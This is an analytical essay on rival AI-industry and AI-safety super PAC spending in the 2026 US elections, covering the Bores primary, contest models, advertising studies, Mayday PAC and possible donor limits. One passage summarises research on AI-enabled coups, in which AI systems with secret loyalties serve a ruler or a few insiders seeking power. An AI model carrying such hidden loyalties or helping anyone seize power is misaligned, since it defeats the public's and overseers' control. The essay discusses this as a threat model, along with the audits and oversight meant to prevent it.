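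The other evidence leaves it unclear how much the money mattered. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, while polls in May showed him trailing by at most four points, and some showed him ahead. Much of this improvement came before the safety groups' heaviest spending and might have resulted from the publicity that Leading the Future gave him. Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before AI companies made him a target. He lost by about five points after $14 million of late help, though he might have lost by more without it.

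### A model of two rival spenders

The economist Gordon Tullock described a simple contest in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) that helps separate what rival spending can restore from what it cannot. Two sides compete for a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the industry spends x and safety donors spend y, the industry's chance is

x / (x + y).

Each side also has a stake, the amount that winning is worth to it. The industry's stake is V and the safety donors' stake is W. The industry chooses its spending, x, to maximize its expected gain, V·x/(x + y) − x. Another dollar raises its expected winnings by V·y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. Safety donors, who spend y, stop when W·x/(x + y)² equals one. Together, these conditions give x/y = V/W, so each side spends in proportion to its stake.

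If both stakes are 100, the two sides spend the same amount, and the first condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1. Each side spends 25 and has an even chance of winning. If the industry's stake is 100 and the safety donors' is 50, solving the same conditions gives spending of about 22.2 for the industry and 11.1 for the donors. The industry spends twice as much, so it wins two times out of three.

| Stakes (industry, safety donors) | Spending | Industry's chance of winning | Total spent |
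|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 and 50 | 22.2 and 11.1 | 67% | 33.3 |
| 100 and 10 | 8.3 and 0.8 | 91% | 9.1 |

In this model, a side that spends nothing against a spending opponent is certain to lose, so safety donors with a stake of 50 raise their side's chance of winning from zero to a third. This is the simplest form of the counterweight argument. In the last row, the industry faces weak opponents, spends the least, and nearly always wins, so low spending does not prove that money has little influence.

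But the odds depend only on the people who spend. Suppose the stakes are in millions of dollars and a million citizens would each lose $100 if the industry won. Their combined stake is also 100, but if none of them gives money, the figures in the table stay the same. The figures would also be the same if all of them preferred the industry's policy. Two equally rich opposing donors produce even odds whether the public is divided equally or nine to one.

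A small change to the formula can account for voters' existing views, which also affect elections. Suppose those views give the safety side 60 points and the industry side 40, and each unit a side spends adds one point to its total. The safety side's chance of winning is its share of all the points.

| Spending | Safety side's chance |
|---|---|
| Neither side spends | 60% |
| The industry spends 25 | 48% |
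| Both spend 25 | 57% |
| Both spend 250 | 52% |

Matching the industry's 25 restores most of the voters' original advantage, but matching its 250 restores much less, because the two donors' money now outweighs voters' initial views. This result assumes that each side's share of spending matters. In the voting formula that Chamon and Kaplan used, only the difference between the two sides matters, so equal sums cancel completely however large they are. The counterweight argument depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth, because large equal sums considerably reduce voters' influence if shares matter but don't reduce it if only the difference matters.

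Tullock's basic formula fits the Bores race poorly. Based on the AI groups' spending alone, it gives Bores a 70% chance of winning. Including Michael Bloomberg's $10 million lowers that to about 52%, but Kalshi put his chance at 31%. Bores lost, though one defeat cannot disprove a probability. Still, the formula leaves out Lasher's endorsements and assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of support. Super PACs get less for their money than campaigns do, because stations must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates before an election, and super PACs cannot organise a candidate's volunteers or pay campaign staff.

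Extra money also buys less as it accumulates. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had earlier guessed that donating another $85,000 on one day in October 2025 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, $19.4 million would have raised it by more than 200 points. The guess was about early donations made directly to the campaign and may have been reasonable for those, but it cannot apply to millions of dollars of late advertising.

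### What advertising does to votes

Researchers have trouble measuring the effect of political advertisements because campaigns buy more of them in close races. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw addressed this problem in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), which covered elections from 2000 to 2018 for six kinds of office, from president to state treasurer. They compared neighbouring counties with similar voters on either side of a media market boundary. Stations sell advertising by media market, so these counties may see very different numbers of advertisements. They also examined how the vote in each county changed when one party's advertising advantage changed.

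Advertising affected the result in every kind of race, but much more in lesser-known contests than in presidential elections. It worked mainly by changing people's minds, not by getting a party's supporters to vote. The study measured one party's advertising advantage over the other, so its results suggest that two equal campaigns would largely cancel out. It did not test whether very large equal sums drown out voters' own views.

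Experiments suggest that campaigning has little effect on votes in high-profile contests. In a 2020 study, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to about 34,000 people across 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed people's intended vote by less than one percentage point. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, mostly on mail, phone calls and visits, and estimated the average effect on general election votes as zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

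The effect of advertising also depends on when it runs. For a study published in 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign to randomise when its early television advertisements ran in different markets. The advertisements raised his support substantially, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. This supports spending shortly before a vote, while danieleth's argument for introducing an unfamiliar candidate supports spending early. Both can be true if voters remember who a candidate is but forget why an advertisement made them like him.

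None of these studies examined a crowded primary in which one group attacks a candidate and another praises him. But they suggest that the AI networks were wise to spend most of their money in primaries. They also give reason to doubt that the money was wasted just because Bores lost. An effect of two or three points would not have been enough for him to win, but it would be valuable in many House primaries.

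### Why win rates mislead

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, but that could have happened even if its money had no effect. If, hypothetically, 40 of them ran in safe seats with a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had even chances, about 43 would be expected to win without the group's help. The success rate therefore means little without an estimate of how many would have won anyway.

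Several donors also often back the same winner. Common Dreams reported that Leading the Future spent over $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won a Democratic primary in Illinois, but cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups helped her too. Each of these funders can list her as a success.

Defeats can mislead in the other direction, because a donor who puts the most money into the hardest races will often lose even if the money helps. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Her defeat in a heavily Republican state was a surprise, but spending that much on a normally safe seat suggests that someone thought she needed help.

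Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) found that super PACs spent a record $46 million on New York City's 2025 primary and failed in most of the competitive races where they invested heavily. The civic group noted that voters preferred candidates who used the city's matching funds, which add public money to small donations. Those candidates may have been more popular to begin with, so the results do not prove that matching funds beat super PACs. But they show that candidates can win against very large spending without a rival billionaire's support, at least where the public helps pay for campaigns, as it does not in races for Congress.

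### Escalation and restraint

Matching an opponent's money can start an arms race. In Tullock's contest with equal stakes, the odds are even whether both sides spend 1 or both spend 25, so the lower amount saves each side 24. But if one side spends only 1, the other does best by spending 9 and winning 90% of the time. Each side therefore has a reason to spend more, even though both would be better off if neither did.

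Losing the Bores race seems to have pushed safety donors to give more. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the time of the primary, and its organisers told Axios that the surge reflected a backlash against the industry's spending. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had not given any more by then, so the new money must have come from other donors.

Leading the Future had more trouble keeping its donors. NDTV Profit reported that Greg Brockman withdrew his planned second gift of $25 million after "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees over the Bores race. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give to it again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Democrats and Silicon Valley.

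Both networks also spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI they had not asked for. Leading the Future said that advertising does more in primaries. Research supports that, and the network spent $27.4 million on primaries. The two explanations could both be true, since a group that expects its support to embarrass candidates has another reason to avoid close general elections.

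This retreat is awkward for the counterweight argument because rival donations do not seem to have caused much of it. The pressure came largely from OpenAI's employees, who had influence over Brockman because the company needs them, and from voters, whose dislike of the industry made AI money risky for candidates. Safety donors may have contributed indirectly, since the fight over Bores would have received less attention if only one side had been spending.

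The restraint may not last, since either side can end it alone. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose candidates that Leading the Future backs.

### Candidates who disagreed with their funders

Donors can help choose who holds office more easily than they can control what that person does. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams also departed from the network's message by calling for federal guardrails.

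Other recipients have stayed closer to their backers' position. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, acknowledged concerns about AI but stressed the need to preserve American innovation and competitiveness. He may have already held this view, in which case the money was a reward for it and did not change his mind.

These statements weaken the claim that AI money buys obedience, but a politician can promise guardrails in general and still vote for a weak federal law that overrides state laws. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office". Nobody can test that prediction until members have voted on an AI bill, ideally one on which their funders and voters disagree.

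Donalds's example also shows that safety donors can't promise how the legislators they support will act. If a candidate can take $2 million from one network and then contradict it, a legislator whom Public First helps can do the same. This independence is good for democracy, since officials should answer to voters, but it makes safety donors' spending harder to justify as a way of protecting popular laws.

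### Why blocking a law takes less power than passing one

Even if the two networks' money cancelled out in every election, it might not cancel out in Congress. A bill must pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents need to succeed at only one stage. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which means 41 can stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited this rule after the election when he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition, saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

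Suppose an AI safety bill must clear a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president, with an independent 80% chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Change | Chance that the bill becomes law |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Supporters make one stage certain | 41% |
| Opponents halve the chance at one stage | 16% |
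| Opponents halve one stage, and supporters raise the other four to 95% | 33% |

Supporters of a federal safety bill would have to make large gains at four stages to offset damage at a fifth. An industry donor can concentrate on a few committee members or senators, while safety donors must help many more. The industry would therefore have an advantage even if both sides had equal budgets. Opponents who do not stop the bill can still demand concessions in return for letting it through.

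The best-known study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), shows how strong this advantage is. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues randomly chose 98 of the issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. They compared each side's resources, including money, staff and contacts in government, with the outcome. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed by the end.

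The side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win, partly because both sides usually included some rich and well-connected groups, so their resources were often fairly balanced. A small environmental group might be allied with a large company that would profit from the same rule. That resembles the safety donors' alliance with people at Anthropic, and it somewhat supports the idea that opposing money can prevent either side from dominating.

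But Baumgartner and colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. Existing policy already reflects earlier contests that wealthier groups often won, so a balanced fight that leaves it unchanged can preserve their advantage. Lobbyists also paid little attention to many of the problems that worried ordinary people, especially the poor. Because the study covered issues that already had lobbyists, it cannot measure what happens to issues without them. The comparison with super PACs is also limited, because lobbying a member of Congress is different from threatening to unseat her.

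Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which can help safety donors too. Congress would have to pass a law to override state AI rules, so supporters of those rules need only stop it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill that needed only a simple majority to pass. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First existed yet, so the moratorium's opponents won without a super PAC network to protect them.

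If neither side can pass a federal law, the industry avoids new federal safeguards, and safety donors keep the state laws they support. Rogelberg similarly said that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. Voters would gain less from this stalemate. Most want Washington to do more about AI, and more prefer federal leadership than prefer state leadership, but each of the two well-funded networks can block the other's version of a national law.

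## Whether safety donors weaken their own case against concentrated power

A few donors who can help block a national law hold some of the concentrated power that many people in AI safety warn about. Critics call this inconsistent. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what kind of power those warnings are about.

### What the warnings are about

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize control of a state needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later use. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its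 skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup. The paper recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, overseeing AI projects more closely, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers.

Dario Amodei has given a warning that is closer to campaign finance. In his January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" that would give a few people outsize political influence (Fortune, 2026). He has said he is uncomfortable with how much power the leaders of AI companies have gained, "almost overnight, almost by accident". The essay also discusses AI-enabled dictatorship and counts AI companies among the groups that might try to take power.

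A gift to a super PAC is a clear case of private wealth buying political influence, which Amodei warned about. His own $1 million gift to Public First is tiny compared with a trillion-dollar fortune, but it works in the same way. Such gifts have little in common with the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, because the candidate still needs votes and can ignore the donor once elected.

Critics also have to direct the charge of inconsistency at particular people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are researchers, and what they wrote does not bind a donor like Michael Cohen. Amodei both gave the warning and made the donation, so the charge fits him better than most.

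### Hypocrisy

Safety donors' warning about concentrated power could be true even if they are hypocrites, which is the simplest version of the charge against them. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer, and Amodei's donation has no bearing on whether enormous fortunes would damage democracy. The donation may even support his point, because if someone who worries about wealthy people's political influence still spends $1 million on an election, people who don't worry about it will probably spend more.

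Hypocrisy matters more as evidence of whether to trust someone. Most voters cannot check claims about AI risk themselves, so they have to judge whether the people making them are honest. Transformer noted that Public First Action names "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue but declines to discuss its own donors. The group's spokesman also accused "anti-regulatory voices" of trying to buy the election, and Transformer argued that this criticism was much less persuasive while the group kept its own funding hidden.

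Transformer acknowledged that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help the public assess dangerous products, while campaign disclosures help prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to persuade them. Someone could consistently support the first and not the second. But the case for both is that outsiders should be able to check what powerful organisations do, and Public First has not explained why this should apply to AI developers and not to its own donors.

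### Making the practice normal

A second version of the charge is about the donations' effect on politics, whatever the donors believe. People who warn about concentrated wealth would normally be among the first to object when a billionaire tries to choose a member of Congress. If they do the same, their objections carry less weight, and other donors can cite their donations as a precedent.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made a related argument in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), before either AI network existed. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants. He thought every group needs some power to get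 anything done, and he did not accuse anyone of selfishness. But he believed the AI safety community sought more power than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on persuading elites.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone wants power for good reasons, since a selfish person would give the same reasons. Ngo argued that people therefore look at who would gain power from a proposal and resist it if one group would gain too much, even if the arguments for it are good. He listed criticism of billionaire philanthropy as one form of this resistance. He recommended more work on informing the public and on ways to prevent anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will be tempted to control everyone who might spoil it.

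The 2026 campaign partly fits this account. David Sacks dismissed Anthropic's support for regulation as a strategy for regulatory capture, and Micah Lasher used the money behind Alex Bores against him. But the industry's spending provoked at least as much resistance. Ngo had noted that AI companies seek power too, and thought the public already expected it of them. His claim that safety advocates seek more power than other groups is also an impression, not a measurement, and the NRA and large trade unions could plausibly seek as much or more.

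A critical review posted below Ngo's article argued that he had underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of partisan conflict once the public cared about it. The reviewer expected the issue to become polarised whatever its advocates did, unless the electoral system changed. If so, safety donors would gain less goodwill from restraint than Ngo hoped, but they would have another reason to fund electoral reform.

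### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most serious version of the charge is that safety donors have appointed themselves to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) made this criticism of the academic study of human extinction and other global catastrophes. It called this research vital but objected that a small, unusual group dominated it. Most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and its most influential work combined three uncommon beliefs: that humanity should develop into something better than human, that the best future contains the most total happiness, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly.

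Cremer and Kemp followed the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. They also traced the field's money to a few very rich people. Elon Musk gave $10 million to help start one institute, and Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants concerning risks from AI by December 2021. Both worked at institutes with ties to donors like these, so their criticism came from inside the field.

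Cremer and Kemp accepted that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about what to give up to prevent it. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that if "we" steer humanity to safety, there will be time to think about what comes next. Cremer and Kemp asked who "we" was. Ord considered AI the largest source of existential risk this century, but he recommended research into making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp thought this reflected an attachment to the technology that other people might not share.

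The same objection applies to the choice of safeguards in 2026. Anthropic's February announcement asked for transparency from AI developers and for policies to keep America ahead in the AI race. People who think the race itself is too dangerous might want a halt, and people who expect to lose their jobs might want AI companies to pay compensation, but neither group has a donor as rich as Anthropic. Cremer and Kemp thought it was risky to give a tiny minority special influence over research on these questions, and riskier still to let that minority shape the resulting policies.

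The money could soon come from even fewer sources. Pirate Wires expected many of the newly rich employees of AI companies to donate through a few funders connected to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. It expected these employees to give $100 billion. If 1% of that went to AI policy, it would be $1 billion, about five times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk by the end of 2021. The staff of two or three organisations could then decide which ideas about AI safety had professional advocates.

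Industry donors cannot defend themselves with this objection, because a company that builds powerful AI without binding rules also decides how much risk other people bear. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished their paper, they added that the dominant approach suited elites who were contributing to the danger. Anthropic's founders are open to this criticism in a way that Cohen is not, because they are building the technology as well as choosing which safeguards to promote.

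### Two replies, and the effect of lab equity

Safety donors have a good answer to anyone who compares campaign donations to a coup. They can reply that their influence is easier to resist and reverse than control over advanced AI would be. Bores lost despite the safety groups' spending, and every member of the House faces voters again after two years, whereas a ruler who controlled an army of machines might never have to.

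But it fits poorly with the donors' claim that the matter is urgent. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it argued that AI policy decisions "in the next few years" would affect nearly every part of public life and the balance of power between nations. If that is right, a Congress elected with donors' help could make choices that later Congresses cannot undo. Even ordinary laws often outlast the people who passed them, because the obstacles to passing a law also make it hard to repeal.

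Lab equity weakens the reply further. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and gives away 80% of them. If the remaining $2 billion in shares then rises fivefold, she has $10 billion again. Voters could reject her candidates in one election, and she could return for the next with far more money. Other people can contest her influence only if they have comparable resources, and those most likely to have them are other shareholders in AI companies. The two networks might then continue to balance each other while everyone else's influence shrank.

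Donors can also point out that they want rules for their own companies. Pirate Wires reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. People who wanted only to make their employers more powerful would be unlikely to sign it. Closer oversight of AI companies is also one of the protections that Davidson and colleagues recommend, so safety donors are partly funding a remedy for the danger they describe.

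The California and New York laws address only part of that danger, since an executive could quietly use AI to gain political power without causing any of the deaths, injuries or damage they cover. More importantly, a law that regulates Anthropic does not limit Amodei's political donations. Mandatory testing could delay the company's next model, but he could still give $1 million or $1 billion to a super PAC. If testing held back competitors more than Anthropic, it could make him richer and let him spend more on politics.

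Rules for AI companies therefore help address the warning about control of AI but not the one about huge fortunes. Taxes would do more about the fortunes, and Amodei's essay supports progressive taxation. But the policies Anthropic listed when it first gave to Public First Action did not include progressive taxation.

### Mayday PAC

A third reply is that people can use a bad system without approving of it. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, acted on this idea in 2014 when he and the Republican strategist Mark McKinnon founded Mayday PAC, a super PAC meant to end super PACs. It aimed to elect members of Congress who supported campaign finance reform and would change the law that allowed it to exist. "Ironic, I get it. But embrace the irony," Lessig said, as quoted in Moniz's *A Super PAC to end all Super PACs*.

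He told Harvard Law School that he felt no guilt about using a system that favours the very rich to create one that represents rich and poor more equally. He thought reformers had no better option than to work within the existing system. He wanted public funding built on small donations, perhaps through vouchers like Seattle's.

Mayday also tried to raise its money differently from other super PACs. It aimed to raise $5 million from the public by 4 July, which wealthy donors promised to match. The radio programme On the Media reported that at least 50,000 people helped it reach the target. If they gave the whole $5 million, the average gift was about $100 or less. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the group claimed to have more than $12 million, including the matching money and $2 million raised in May. Ballotpedia's *Mayday PAC* puts its receipts for the year at $11.2 million, based on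 federal filings.

The group spent $7.9 million on eight races. Ballotpedia's figures by candidate, shown in the table, add up to about $300,000 less.

| Race | Mayday's listed spending | Result for Mayday's side |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 6th House district | $2.1 million | Lost |
| New Hampshire, Republican Senate primary | $1.6 million | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $1.4 million | Lost |
| South Dakota, Senate | $1.2 million | Lost |
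| Iowa, 3rd House district | $0.7 million | Lost |
| New Hampshire, 1st House district | $0.3 million | Lost |
| Arizona, 7th House district | $0.15 million | Won |
| North Carolina, 3rd House district | $0.1 million | Won |

Only about 3% of the money went to the two winners, and both were running in safe seats. Lessig had already told the New Yorker, as HuffPost reported, that it was "completely plausible that we win nothing" and that other reformers would then blame him. Some did, and Mediaite's *Super PAC to End All Super PACs Loses Most of Their Races* reported complaints that he had taken money that established reform groups could have used better.

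MAYDAY.US (2014), the group's own post-election statement, presented the results more favourably. In Michigan, the group had attacked Fred Upton, a powerful committee chairman who was not expecting a serious contest. By its account, the advertisements cut his net approval by more than 10 points and forced him to spend money he had been saving. It called this a "tax" that would make other members think twice about opposing reform. In the New Hampshire primary, its little-known candidate, Jim Rubens, rose from 9% in the polls in July to 23.5% of the vote. The group also concluded that party loyalty had overwhelmed its issue wherever control of Congress seemed at stake.

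These figures came from an interested party, and they don't show how much of the change the advertising caused. The pattern still resembles the Bores race, where an expensive campaign may have helped a candidate, but not enough. Opponents of spending limits drew a different lesson. *MayDay PAC's Candidates Sink*, published by the Institute for Free Speech, quoted the institute's president, David Keating, who hoped Lessig had learned that "money doesn't buy results". Eight races, several of them long shots, are too few to show that.

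Mayday had planned to try again in 2016 and elect a majority for reform, but its receipts fell to about $270,000 in 2015, and it spent only $32,893 on advertising for and against candidates in the 2016 cycle. Its failure doesn't make Lessig's moral argument wrong, but it does show that the argument depends on a prediction that the plan will work. If the plan fails, the result is one more super PAC under the same rules as before.

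Safety donors can use only part of Lessig's defence. If Mayday had succeeded, it would have ended groups like itself and reduced its rich donors' political influence. Public First's supporters can still argue that they are a counterweight, but they cannot say that they are using concentrated wealth to abolish its power, because unlimited spending would continue even if Public First got every AI law it wanted. Donors with lab equity might even end up with more of that power.

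### Limits that donors could accept

Donors who take these objections seriously could limit themselves without waiting for Congress. Anthropic already keeps its own gifts out of elections, though those gifts may still free other donors' money for campaigns. The table compares five further limits.

| Limit | Objection it answers | What it leaves unanswered | Have safety donors adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
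| Full disclosure | Hypocrisy about transparency | Unequal influence | Partly. Anthropic and some individuals gave openly, but Public First Action does not name its donors |
| Spending cap tied to opponents' spending | Normalising large donations, since it allows them only in response | Donors still choose whom to defend | No public commitment |
| Small-donor matching | Self-appointment, in part | Large donors still choose the cause | No public commitment |
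| Independent board | Self-appointment and financial conflicts | The amount of money | No public example for political giving |
| Support for campaign finance reform | Normalising large donations | Little changes until a law passes | No public campaign by the main donors |

Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt, but Mayday found that it has a drawback. The group named everyone who gave more than $200. In an interview broadcast by KASU (2014), Lessig said that Upton had contacted some of its largest donors, directly or through others, to express his displeasure. A safety donor whose business depends on Congress might fear the same. Mayday nevertheless kept its policy at the time, which makes its commitment to openness more convincing than a general statement in favour of transparency would be.

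Safety groups could apply the counterweight argument to themselves by promising never to spend more in a race than the industry had spent against their candidate. In the Bores primary, this cap would have cut their spending from $19.4 million to $8.2 million. If it also counted Michael Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher, they could have spent $18.2 million, so the groups would need to specify in advance whose spending counts. The cap would also have prevented Public First from spending $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee unless the industry had spent at least that much against her.

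Prompt reporting of advertising would let a safety group follow such a cap fairly closely, and several super PACs could agree to share one limit. The Supreme Court's objection to Arizona's matching funds would not apply, because a private promise involves no government money. A hostile group could still attack in the last few days, too late for a response, so the promise might have to allow some spending in advance. But if voters respond only to the difference between the two sides' spending, a credible promise to match every attack could discourage attacks altogether.

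Small-donor matching would make large donors wait for other people's support. Under a one-to-one rule, Amodei could give $1 million only after 10,000 people had given $100 each. Public First's roughly $26 million in reported advertising would have required 130,000 such people, more than twice as many as Mayday attracted. A poor response would not prove that the public disagreed, since Mancur Olson's theory predicts that most people will leave the cost to others. But Mayday found 50,000 donors for an issue that commentators had said voters didn't care about. IVN reported Lessig's argument that a super PAC with many contributors would be more effective than one run by a few billionaires. Matching would only partly achieve this, because half the money would still come from rich donors.

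An independent board could choose which candidates to support after donors had given their money. To deal with financial conflicts, the board could exclude anyone who owns lab equity, and donors would need to have no power to dismiss its members. Anthropic already has a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But the trust does not govern the founders' political giving. A board that donors appointed might also share their opinions. Choosing members of the public by lot would answer Cremer and Kemp more fully, because such a board would not be an elite under the definition they used.

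Supporting campaign finance reform would bring safety donors closest to Lessig's position, but it could also divide their coalition. After 2014, according to Ballotpedia, Mayday began asking large donors to give only to candidates who supported fundamental reform. Mayday described Walter Jones as the only Republican in Congress who publicly supported changing how campaigns are funded. A safety donor who made the same pledge today might have few Republicans to support, and Public First wants allies in both parties. Donors could avoid that problem by funding a disclosure measure like the one Arizona voters approved in 2022, because it would not depend on which candidates they backed.
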